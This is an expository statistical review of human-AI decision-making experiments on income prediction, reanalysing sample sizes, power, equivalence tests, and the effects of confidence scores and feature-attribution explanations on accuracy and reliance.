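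The test assumes that the difference between two bands varies from person to person by about the same amount for every pair of bands. If it doesn't, the test's p-values are too small. The strictest standard correction for this treats F(4,256) = 15.8 as F(1,64) = 15.8, which still gives a p of only about .0002. The corresponding result in the second experiment depends more on the assumption. The same correction turns F(8,96) = 3.81 into F(2,24) = 3.81, and p rises to about .04.

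The overall increase in switching is less certain than the change in pattern. Its p-value of .035 is not strong evidence by itself, and the much smaller p-values from Tukey's test are hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. With three groups of nine and F(2,24) = 4.17, no pair can have a Tukey p-value below about .02 if the test uses the same estimate of chance variation as the F-test. Zhang and colleagues reported .011 and less than .001, so they must have used a different estimate. They may have treated each person's five band scores as if they came from five different people, which would make the p-values too small. If the three averages were spaced as the published p-values imply, the F-test's estimate would give roughly .03 for confidence against attributions and a non-significant .1 for confidence against the baseline.

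Another difficulty is that each participant's switch percentages are based on few decisions. A participant saw eight cases in each band, and only disagreements with the AI counted. Suppose that in the top band the AI is right 95% of the time and a person's first guess is right 85% of the time. They would then disagree in 10% to 20% of cases, or about one or two of the eight. With a single disagreement, the person's switch percentage for that band is either 0% or 100%.

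Some people probably had no disagreements with the AI in a band, which would leave their switch percentage undefined because there is nothing to divide by. If the disagreement rate is 15%, the chance of having none in eight cases is 27%. Yet the numbers in brackets after F match a complete set of scores, with a value for every person in every band. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they scored the empty bands, and the choice could matter. Entering 0% would make people look more reluctant to follow a confident AI than they were, and entering 100% would make them look more willing.

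The hidden-answer conditions avoid this problem for confidence scores. Participants who could not see the AI's answer had to choose whether to delegate in all 40 trials, so each made eight real decisions in every band. The pattern in these conditions was similar, so it is unlikely to result from the small number of disagreements in the other conditions. There was no hidden-answer condition for attributions, so the result for them could not be checked in this way.

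### What nine people can show

A study with too few participants can miss a real effect, which is called a false negative or type II error. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* warns that small samples can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a treatment is ineffective. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. *Have I Got the Power?* (2022) explains that the statistician Jacob Cohen thought it reasonable to accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative, or 80% power.

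The table gives the power of a simple comparison between two groups of nine at the usual threshold of .05. The true difference between the groups is in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals vary within a group.

| True difference | Power with nine per group | People per group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 7% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 26 |
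| 1.4 | 80% | 9 |

By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A comparison of nine people with nine others will usually miss even a large effect. In the first experiment, confidence scores increased switching overall by about 0.5 standard deviations. If feature attributions had increased it by the same amount, a comparison of this size would have missed the effect about five times in six.

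The test of confidence scores had 36 people on each side of the comparison, while the test of attributions had nine. This difference in group size may partly explain why one display had a significant effect and the other did not.

More trials can only partly make up for having few people. With 40 trials, each person's switch percentage is less noisy than it would be with ten, which makes an effect easier to detect. But people differ in how readily they take advice, and those differences remain however many trials they do. If two or three of the nine happened to be unusually stubborn, the group's average would be low.

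The feedback after practice may have added to these differences. Ten trials are too few to measure a model's accuracy well, so one participant could have learned that the AI was right 60% of the time and another 90%. Such chance differences may not average out in a group of nine as they would in a large group.

A result of p = .66 is thus weak evidence about the size of the effect. With nine people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages extends about one standard deviation either side of the estimate, which leaves room for a large effect of attributions in at least one direction. To show that any effect is too small to matter, researchers would have to decide in advance which range of effects is negligible, and then find a confidence interval that lies entirely within it. If they set the limit at 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, they would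 need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if attributions had no effect.

The comparison behind p = .66 also doesn't test trust calibration, because it compares how often the two groups switched on average, and trust calibration depends on when they switched. For example, people in the baseline group might adopt the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements in every confidence band, while people who see attributions might do so in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% as the model's confidence rises. The second group would have much better trust calibration, but both groups would average 50%, so even a perfectly precise comparison of averages would show no difference.

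The proper test would be whether switching rose more steeply with confidence in the attribution group than in the baseline group. Like the main test of confidence scores, it would benefit from the repeated trials, because each person would serve as their own comparison. Zhang and colleagues report this kind of test only for all three groups together, and a significant result there could come entirely from the confidence group. For attributions alone, they give only a chart in which nine people's switching stayed roughly flat as confidence rose. The chart is evidence against a very strong effect, since we would expect to see some rise if attributions had worked as well as confidence scores. But noise could hide a rise half as steep.

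### The separate recruitment

Zhang and colleagues assigned the first 72 people to conditions at random, so any differences between those groups, apart from the display, were due to chance. They recruited the nine people in the attribution group later, for a second experiment. Any difference between the attribution group and the baseline could therefore partly reflect differences between the two batches of workers, and a larger sample would not have fixed this.

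The people available on an online marketplace vary with the day, the hour and the other work on offer. If attributions raised switching by 10 percentage points but the later batch was 10 points less inclined to take advice, the two groups would look identical. If the later batch was more inclined to take advice, the same result could hide a harmful effect. The data cannot be used to separate the effect of the display from any difference between the batches, and the p-values do not account for that difference.

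The two batches of participants may not have differed much. The task and pay were the same, and first guesses were right 65% of the time in the first experiment and 63% in the second. This suggests that the batches had similar skill, but it doesn't show whether they were equally willing to take advice. Including attributions as another condition in the first experiment, or recruiting a new baseline group alongside the nine participants, would have been a simple way to avoid the problem.

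The separate recruitment also affects the comparison people usually cite, between the two displays. Switching was significantly more common with confidence scores than with attributions, even on the more cautious estimate of about .03. This is some evidence that the displays differ, and it is stronger than the evidence that attributions have no effect, but it comes from only nine people in one batch and nine in another.

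Zhang and colleagues discuss three limitations: their participants were not experts, the task was artificial, and confidence scores help only if the model is well calibrated. They also acknowledge that another visual design for the attributions might work better. They do not mention the attribution group's size or separate recruitment, or explain why they chose nine people per condition. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* argues that researchers should justify their sample sizes, because a small sample may not reflect the population they want to describe.

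### A reanalysis of the accuracy results

Zhang and colleagues present the results for individual groups mostly in charts, which makes them hard to reuse. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, obtained averages and standard deviations for final accuracy in the three groups of the second experiment. They had to read such figures off charts for many experiments, so the numbers may be slightly off. The intervals in the last column follow from these figures and are in percentage points.

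| Group | Average final accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from baseline, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (answer only) | 70.0% | 6.6 points | |
| Confidence score | 69.8% | 5.4 points | −0.2 (−6 to +6) |
| Feature attributions | 65.5% | 10.5 points | −4.5 (−13 to +4) |

On these figures, attributions could have done anything from lowering accuracy by 13 points to raising it by 4. The best estimate is a fall of 4.5 points. If it were real, that fall would cancel most of the gain that people in the first experiment got from having an AI, from 65% on their first guesses to about 70% on their final answers. Scores also varied most in the attribution group, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The bars may have helped some people and confused others, but in a group of nine, one or two very low scores could produce the same figures.

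If the standard deviations were about 6 points in all the groups, the first experiment's comparison of 36 people with 36 others had 80% power to detect a difference in accuracy of about 4 points. Confidence scores therefore probably did not improve accuracy by much more than that, but the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 1 or 2 points.

Schemmer and colleagues combined Zhang and colleagues' two comparisons with nine others, from six experiments on different tasks, and found no significant difference in accuracy between people who had explanations and people who had only the AI's answer. Those two comparisons received less than a tenth of the total weight because their groups were small. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so the combined result cannot show whether one display is better than the other.

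A later meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), estimates that feature attributions raise accuracy by an average of 0.11 standard deviations over the AI's answer alone. An experiment would need about 1,300 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of that size. If the estimate is roughly right, Zhang and colleagues had almost no chance of finding an effect on accuracy, so their failure to find one is little evidence that none exists.

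Both meta-analyses concern accuracy, so they can't confirm or refute the more distinctive claim about switching. Switching can change without any change in accuracy, as it did in the first experiment.

### How later authors have used the result

Zhang and colleagues describe the attribution result in three ways. They write that they "found no evidence" that attributions calibrated trust better than the baseline, which is accurate. They also write that the results "suggest a lack of effect", which is a claim about attributions rather than about the evidence. And they call the hypothesis "rejected", although they had only failed to find support for it.

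Later authors tend to repeat the stronger versions. Schemmer and colleagues write that explanations did not affect trust in the experiment. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) says the experiment showed that local explanations (explanations of single predictions) have no noticeable effect on trust calibration. Neither summary mentions that the explanation group had nine members, although Schemmer and colleagues give the number in a chart.

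*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) bases a theory on the experiment's finding that confidence improved trust calibration more than "feature graphs" did. It explains the difference by arguing that such graphs are "epistemically opaque", meaning that they don't make clear which features mattered to the decision and why. This may well be true of many attribution displays, but the experiment offers only modest support for the explanation, because the nine people recruited later may have switched less often than the nine recruited earlier for other reasons.

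The same mistake can occur with far more data. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. They found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, and they suggest that researchers may wish to give both less attention. With this much data, a large and consistent benefit is unlikely. But the experiments they compared differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems as well as their displays. The researchers acknowledge that much of the variation remains unexplained and that they had too few studies to test how explanations interact with other factors.

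A direct replication would tell us more than any reanalysis. It would randomly assign people to see the baseline, the confidence score or the attributions, with perhaps 200 in each group. A test specified in advance would then check whether switching rises with the model's confidence. Nobody appears to have published such a replication. At the original average payment of $4.16 per person, 600 participants would cost about $2,500 before the marketplace's fees.

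Studies in this area often have small samples and no replications. Martius et al. (2026) describe many quantitative studies at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, as underpowered. One suggested reason is that calculating how many participants a study needs requires estimating the size of the effect and the variation between people, which is difficult without statistical training.

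*Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) is harsher. Collins had read hundreds of experimental papers while looking for ways to use AI in financial decisions, and found that fewer than 10% had openly available data. Few of the researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, and most of those Collins asked for data or materials did not reply. Collins doubts that many of the experiments will be replicated, because other researchers would have to rebuild the models and software. Collins therefore recommends changing one's mind only slightly after any single result.

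Collins does not discuss the income prediction experiments, and the advice suits one half of the 2020 paper better than the other. In a randomised comparison, confidence scores changed how often participants switched to the AI's answer, with a very small p-value. The effect is also what one would expect when people learn that an answer has a nine in ten chance of being right. It would be surprising if it failed to replicate with similar participants and a calibrated model. The result for attributions comes from nine people and should hardly change anyone's mind. Someone who already expected the bars to have a modest effect, good or bad, has little reason to think otherwise.

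## Larger tests of adding an explanation to the AI's answer

The 2020 experiment had only nine people in its attribution group. Two larger experiments with census data also tested explanations. In the 2021 experiment, researchers added an explanation to the AI's answer alone, while in the 2019 experiment, researchers added one to an answer that already came with a confidence score.

These designs measure different effects because an explanation can help in two ways. It can give a rough sense of the model's confidence, for example when the bars nearly cancel out, and it can let people check the model's reasons against what they know. People who see only the AI's answer could benefit in both ways, while those who already see the confidence score could benefit only from checking the reasons. An explanation might therefore improve on a bare answer and still add nothing to a confidence score.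 Neither design shows whether to display the explanation or the confidence score when there is room for only one. That requires a direct comparison like the one Zhang and colleagues attempted.

### Adding SHAP to a confidence score

Weerts and colleagues recruited 102 undergraduates from an introductory machine learning course. They trained a model on five attributes from the Adult data and picked people it predicted would earn more than $50,000. They call these predictions alerts, by analogy with fraud detection, where software flags a case and a person decides whether the flag is justified. The students judged whether each alert was right. They always saw the person's attributes, the confidence score and the base value.

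To measure accuracy, Weerts and colleagues had each student judge ten cases twice in a row, first without a SHAP chart and then with one. The comparison is precise because differences in the students' skill and the cases' difficulty cancel out. Students were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it, not a significant difference (p = .346).

McNemar's test, which produced this p-value, uses only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The published statistics imply that students changed about 136 of 978 answers, 74 for the better and 62 for the worse. This split could easily arise by chance. The net gain is 12 answers, or 1.2 percentage points, slightly less than the difference between the rounded averages.

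### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. As with the nine-person attribution group, the data may fail to contradict it only because the experiment is small. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is big enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict that.

Weerts and colleagues set the limit for a negligible difference at 5 percentage points in either direction. They then ran two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the chart lowers accuracy by at least 5 points and the other against the possibility that it raises accuracy by at least 5. If *d* is the observed difference, SE its standard error and δ the limit, the two test statistics are:

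(*d* + δ) / SE and (*d* − δ) / SE

Weerts and colleagues used two one-sided tests to check whether they could rule out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction. To rule it out, the first test statistic has to be well above zero and the second well below it. They got 5.27 and −3.20, which imply a standard error of about 1.2 points. Both p-values were below .001, so they concluded that any difference was smaller than 5 points.

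At the usual threshold of .05, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the limits. The table applies this rule to two real results and an invented one, with intervals in percentage points.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart added to confidence (Weerts and colleagues) | +1.2 | −0.7 to +3.2 | No | Yes |
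| Attributions added to a bare answer (Zhang and colleagues) | −4.5 | −12 to +3 | No | No |
| Invented trial with thousands of people | +3.0 | +2.0 to +4.0 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test gives the same result for both real experiments, but the equivalence test distinguishes them because only the students' data are precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 points. The invented trial shows that a difference can be real and still fall within the equivalence limits.

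How small a difference must be to count as negligible is a matter of judgement, and 5 points is a generous limit for this task. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, having an AI at all raised people's accuracy by only about 5 points. A chart that added another 3 points would be worth having, and the students' 95% interval, from about −1 to +3.5, includes that gain. It also includes the average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis, which would be less than 1 point if people's scores vary as much as they did in 2020. Weerts and colleagues ruled out a large benefit for their students, but not a small one. They also describe the equivalence test as post hoc, so they may have chosen the limit after seeing the data.

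### What the repeated cases leave open

The calculation treats the 978 pairs of answers as independent, but they come from 102 students who all judged the same ten cases. A student who gains from the chart in one case may well gain in others, so ten answers from one person are less informative than ten answers from ten people.

The small number of cases is a bigger problem. Every student saw the same chart for a given case, so a misleading chart could mislead many of them at once. If the changes that different students made on the same case had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would rise from 1.2 points to almost 3, and the data could no longer rule out a gain of 5 points on a new set of cases. Weerts and colleagues do not report how much the effect varied from case to case.

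The viewing order may also have hidden a benefit of the chart. Students saw the chart just after they had given an answer, and they kept that answer about 86% of the time. Some may have been reluctant to change their minds or unwilling to think the case through again. But a second look could improve people's answers even without a chart. A group that judged each case twice without SHAP would have shown the effect of a second look alone.

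Finally, the students judged only people whom the model had placed above the threshold, so the experiment did not test whether a chart helps people spot high earners the model has missed.

### Mental effort and the students' reasons

A separate round tested whether the SHAP chart made decisions easier, which could still be a reason to show it. Students judged five cases without the chart and then five different cases with it, and rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were 4.74 without the chart and 4.81 with it (p = .51), and an equivalence test indicated that the difference was within half a point.

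This result is less convincing than the one for accuracy. The cases with charts always came last, when students had more practice. Weerts and colleagues also left out two of the five cases with charts because students had found them significantly easier than the other three. If the charts made those two cases easier, leaving them out removed part of the charts' benefit.

Afterwards, the students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how to tell the correct alerts from the false ones. They cited the person's attributes most often, followed by the confidence score. They took a plausible SHAP chart as a sign that the prediction was correct. When a chart looked wrong, they typically adjusted the confidence score up or down in their minds. The charts rarely changed their initial view. Weerts and colleagues stress that the groups wrote with hindsight, so the reports may not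 match what individuals did during the task. Still, the reports suggest that students used the chart mainly to refine the confidence score.

In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged whether a model had correctly predicted the mathematics grades of Portuguese school pupils. This time there were 13 attributes, and participants saw all the information at once. Each person saw some cases with SHAP and others without, and a second group saw the same cases with the two conditions swapped, which removes the problem of the fixed order.

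SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .76), but the estimate was too imprecise to add much to the evidence. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP, the 95% interval for their accuracy with it runs from about 42% to 80%.

Participants evidently read the charts and changed what they paid attention to, though how often they were right did not clearly change. In one case, where the chart showed a pupil's absences as a large contributor to the prediction, 11 of the 29 people with the chart mentioned absences in their written reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the 14 cases.

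### Adding a rule to a bare answer

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations called anchors, which are rules rather than feature attributions, on 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged incomes from the Adult data, and the other half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In each half, 50 people worked without an AI, 50 saw only the AI's answer, and 50 saw the answer with an anchor. Nobody saw a confidence score.

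The workers did 10 practice trials and 50 scored ones. They saw the AI's answer from the start, made a single decision, rated their own confidence and then learned whether they were right. Alufaisan and colleagues balanced the cases so that each possible answer was right half the time, and raised the income threshold to $88,000 to allow for inflation. In the census half, the AI was right in 84% of trials on average.

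Participants predicting income from census data were more accurate with the AI's answer alone (p < .01) or with the answer and the rule (p < .001) than without an AI. The two groups with an AI did not differ significantly (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the answer-only group, they might have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the AI's answer. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right only 69% of the time, neither the answer nor the rule made a significant difference.

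The p-value of .28 is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because it comes from Tukey's test, which raises p-values to correct for multiple comparisons. If the test covered all six groups in the experiment, the uncorrected value would be about .04. Combined with the published effect sizes, that would mean workers who saw the rule scored about 4 points higher than those who saw only the answer, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 8. If the test covered only the three census groups, the uncorrected value would be about .13 and the gain about 3 points.

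The correction is reasonable, because comparing many pairs of groups will sometimes produce a low p-value by chance. Still, the best estimate is a modest benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues argue that low statistical power cannot explain their result. But given how much these workers varied, a simple comparison of 50 people with 50 others has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 5.5 points.

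The workers followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and this gap was larger on the census task. The rule had no significant effect on how often they followed the AI overall (p = .62) or on the gap (p > .16). These tests combine the two tasks, and the gap is a rough measure for census workers because the AI was wrong on only about 8 of each person's 50 trials.

The census workers also had little to gain from overruling such an accurate AI. Only one of the 100 who had an AI was right more often than the AI, and that person had seen the rules.

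### Newer experiments that already show a probability

Several researchers have since added attributions to a display that already shows a score. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that a person's net income was above the median. Each participant judged four people from 20 characteristics, such as age, working hours and health, and earned more for better estimates. One group saw the AI's probability, and another saw the probability with SHAP values. Kornowicz showed these values as both bars and text because people in a pretest had struggled with bars alone.

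The table gives the average Brier score for these two groups and for two others. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Group | People | Average Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Probability only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| SHAP only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and SHAP | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |

A fifth group could choose whether to open the SHAP evidence and never saw the probability. This group had the worst average score, 0.230, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant (p = .154).

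People who saw SHAP as well as the probability scored 0.028 worse than those who saw only the probability. The 95% interval runs from 0.006 better to 0.061 worse, so SHAP may have done some harm but is unlikely to have helped much. The scores are noisy because each person made only four estimates. The effect on time is clearer. People who saw both took about 16 seconds longer per case (p < .001).

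In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 decisions from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on health, credit, fraud and income. (The paper calls the income data Adult, but its size and attributes match ACSIncome.) Participants always saw the model's score and how it ranked among other cases. Sometimes they also saw the four largest attributions, calculated with one of eight versions of the Shapley method.

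None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. For someone who would be right in 75% of cases without attributions, estimated accuracy with them ranges from about 70% to 78%, and the 95% intervals range from 61% to 84%. These intervals are too wide to show that attributions make no meaningful difference, and the published results do not separate income prediction from the other tasks.

However, three versions clearly raised participants' confidence ratings. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. That goes further than their data, because they analysed confidence and accuracy but not how often people followed the model. Someone can feel surer of a decision without being more likely to copy the AI.

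*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same combination in an experiment that revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose when people saw the prediction (p < .001). When they then saw an explanation, their confidence increased but their accuracy did not (p = .960).

The type of explanation may matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with an AI that displayed its confidence. Attributions did not make them more accurate than other kinds of help. Counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, improved accuracy, even though people found them harder to understand. The finding may not carry over to income prediction, because the task was different and each person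 made only eight decisions.

### Explanations that change what people do

Other researchers have found that explanations can affect reliance without clearly improving accuracy. A small study of income prediction and another task, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), found that feature attributions increased overreliance, while examples of similar cases helped.

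*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which divided 320 people between a census task and a student grades task. Some of the researchers had worked on the anchor experiment and had tested confidence displays between the two studies. A language model, GPT-4o, made the predictions. Most participants also saw its written reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and the rest saw only the prediction. The written reasons were not feature attributions, and participants saw no confidence score.

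The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = .44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = .03). Marusich and colleagues found that people relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

These two results are compatible. Suppose an AI is right 74% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o was on the census cases, and an explanation makes people follow the AI 5 percentage points more often whether or not it is right. Their accuracy rises by 5 points on the 74% of cases where the AI is right and falls by 5 points on the other 26%. Overall, it rises by only 2.4 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

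The clearest benefit on the census task came from attribution bars that had been altered and no longer explained the model. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recorded how 78 people responded to the AI's answers and various attribution bars, then trained a neural network to predict these responses with about 74% accuracy. For each new case, they chose a target answer by combining the AI's prediction with people's independent judgement, because the combination was generally more accurate than either alone. They then searched for bars that would lead people to that answer, with the constraint that the bars' total still had to favour the AI's prediction.

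In the test on the census task, 77 people saw the altered bars, 86 saw ordinary SHAP values and 65 saw LIME. The people with altered bars were significantly more accurate. Li and Yin had no group that saw only the AI's answer, so they cannot tell whether the altered bars are better than no explanation, or whether SHAP and LIME help.

But the experiment is evidence that people don't simply ignore attribution bars. Another 82 people saw bars that Li and Yin had designed to push them towards "above" for men and "below" for women, and their errors became significantly more unequal between the sexes. Neither they nor the people with the helpful bars rated the altered bars as less useful or transparent than people with SHAP or LIME rated theirs. Li and Yin had also built the helpful bars around a better answer than the AI's own, and ordinary attributions contain no such information.

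## Later tests of showing confidence, and when it makes decisions more accurate

People who saw confidence scores in the 2020 experiment followed the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Two larger experiments have since found small gains in accuracy. In both, participants saw the AI's answer from the start and made only one decision per case, so the researchers could measure how often people agreed with the AI but not how often they switched to its answer.

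### Adding uncertainty to a prediction

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, recruited 445 people through the online research platform Prolific. Several of the researchers had also worked on the anchor experiment. Each participant judged 40 cases from one of three datasets: the Adult census data, German credit records, or student grades. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For each dataset, there were three groups of about 50 people. One worked without the AI, one saw its prediction, and one saw the prediction with a picture of how uncertain it was. After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and learned whether they were right.

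People who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people without an AI (p < .0001), and people who also saw the uncertainty were more accurate still (p = .049). Marusich and colleagues had preregistered this hypothesis, and the p-value is corrected for comparing three groups. The test statistics imply that showing the prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations and that adding the uncertainty raised it by another 0.27. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, as in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, the uncertainty raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, or one more right answer in 40.

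This gain is an average over the three datasets. On the census task alone, a comparison of two groups of 50 people would detect an effect of that size only about one time in four. The experiment is therefore better evidence that showing people the AI's uncertainty helps in general than that it helps with income prediction.

People's confidence in their own decisions was also most closely tied to their accuracy when they saw the uncertainty, and least closely when they had no AI. They may simply have felt sure whenever the AI was sure, which would give them some of its calibration without making them better judges of their own ability. Decision times did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .14), whereas SHAP values had slowed Kornowicz's participants down.

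A second experiment showed 600 new participants the uncertainty in one of four ways. The display was either a needle or a plot of dots, and it showed either a single probability or a range of probabilities. Marusich and colleagues expected the dots to work best with a range, since dots also show which values in the range are most common. But accuracy did not differ significantly between needles and dots (p = .69) or between single values and ranges (p = .60). With 300 people on each side of these comparisons, a true difference of more than about 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely.

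They conclude that showing uncertainty helps across different designs. However, everyone in the second experiment saw the uncertainty, so its results show only that the four designs worked about equally well. The evidence that showing uncertainty is better than showing the prediction alone comes from the first experiment.

### How the researchers checked the uncertainty

To estimate the uncertainty of a prediction, Marusich and colleagues made 100 copies of the case, altered each one slightly at random, and ran the model on all of them. The spread of the resulting probabilities shows how much the prediction depends on small details. A stable prediction can still be wrong, so they checked the estimates against the true answers. They write that their approach would be "reckless and naive" without those answers.

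The calculation for each case did not use that case's true answer, which a deployed AI would not have either, so the researchers were not adjusting individual displays to fit the outcome. They did use the Brier score, which depends on the true answers, to choose between estimates from the random forest alone and from a combination of three models. Developers of a deployed AI can also check its scores on past cases, but choosing the better method on known cases may make that method look slightly better than it is.

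They also don't describe removing cases with poor Brier scores. For each dataset, they selected 50 cases on which the AI's accuracy was close to its usual level (88% compared with 85% for the census data), and showed each participant a random 40 of them. The AI's confident mistakes could therefore still appear.

Marusich and colleagues report that a Brier score of about 0.25 separates the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. This is almost true by definition, because (*p* − *y*)² is below 0.25 whenever *p* is on the correct side of 50%, so it is a weak check of calibration. A model that was 99% confident in every answer but right only 80% of the time would pass it, despite being poorly calibrated.

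The true answers did affect the choice of cases in another way, because the researchers balanced the cases so that each answer was right half the time. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 100 people in the Adult data a 30% chance of a high income. It answers "below" with 70% confidence and is right about 70 of them. Balancing makes high earners about three times as common relative to low earners, so "below" would be right for only about 42% of such people in the balanced set. The actual distortion was probably smaller, since the researchers also kept the AI's accuracy close to normal. Even so, scores that are calibrated on ordinary records may not be calibrated on the cases in an experiment.

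### Five levels of help with income prediction

Behzad and colleagues tested only income prediction, with 272 people, the 2018 California data and an income threshold of $80,000. After ten practice cases, everyone judged the same 40 cases. The AI, again a random forest, was right on 32 of them.

One group saw the AI's confidence score, and another saw its accuracy on similar people. To calculate that accuracy, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI, a random forest, would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of that person's group that the AI had classified correctly. The tree's predictions were right only 66% of the time, on data where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

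| What participants saw | Average score | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | +1.0 points |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% | +1.6 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | +4.5 (p < .01) |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | +3.5 (p < .05) |

These p-values come from comparisons with people who had no AI. Deciding whether to display confidence requires a comparison with showing the AI's answer alone. Behzad and colleagues did not test this difference in scores, but their figures give an estimated gain of 3.5 points from adding confidence, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 7 if the groups were equal in size. The p-value is about .04, or .25 after correcting for comparisons among all five groups. A test of whether the five groups differ at all falls just short of significance (p ≈ .06).

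Another weakness of the no-AI group as a baseline is that the researchers collected its data in a separate batch, as Zhang and colleagues did with their attribution group, and randomly assigned only the people who had an AI. The comparison between showing confidence and showing only the AI's answer is therefore more reliable, even though its p-value is larger.

The gain over showing only the AI's answer is about 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. The average, weighted by precision, is about 0.3 (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5), which is a little under 3 percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer in 40. Including the 2020 accuracy result would probably lower this estimate.

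### Following right and wrong answers

Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was below 80% on four and above 80% on the other four. The next table shows approximately how often people followed the AI. The figures come from the researchers' statistical models, applied to someone of average age with a typical practice score.

| What participants saw | AI right (32 cases) | AI wrong, low confidence (4) | AI wrong, high confidence (4) |
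|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 93% | 63% | 84% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Answer and confidence score | 96% | 51% | 94% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Compared with showing only the AI's answer, showing confidence scores significantly reduced how often people followed its low-confidence errors and increased how often they followed its high-confidence ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people followed the AI's errors about as often overall with the scores as without them. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the 32 cases where the AI was right. The scores increased people's right answers by about 1.2 in those cases and 0.5 on the low-confidence errors, and reduced them by about 0.4 on the high-confidence errors.

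The mix of errors in this experiment put confidence scores at a disadvantage, because half of the errors were, by design, made at a confidence above 80%. In the 2020 experiment, which spread its cases evenly from 50% to 100% confidence, a calibrated model would make only about 16% of its errors above that level.

Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people had much the same effects as showing its confidence score. Behzad and colleagues suggest that it calibrated trust slightly better, because participants who saw it were a little less likely to follow the AI's errors, but the differences between the two groups were not significant.

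Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time made them follow it more overall, with no sign that they became more selective. This is to be expected, since the number was the same for every case.

### Why trust calibration can improve without accuracy

When a person and the AI disagree on a task with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that on hard cases the AI is right 55% of the time and the person 52%, and that their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 0.55 × 0.48 = 26.4% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.52 × 0.45 = 23.4%. They therefore disagree in 49.8% of cases, and the AI is right in 53% of those.

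Overruling the AI when its confidence is low therefore doesn't improve accuracy on average. In 100 such cases, a person who always kept their own answer would get 52 right, and one who always took the AI's would get 55. Only eight of the 40 cases in the 2020 experiment were in the lowest confidence band, so at these rates, switching from one policy to the other would change a participant's score by about a quarter of one answer.

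The general rule doesn't require independent errors. If *a* is the AI's accuracy on some group of cases and *h* is the person's, both figures include the cases where the two are right together. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

*a* − *h* = (share where only the AI is right) − (share where only the person is right)

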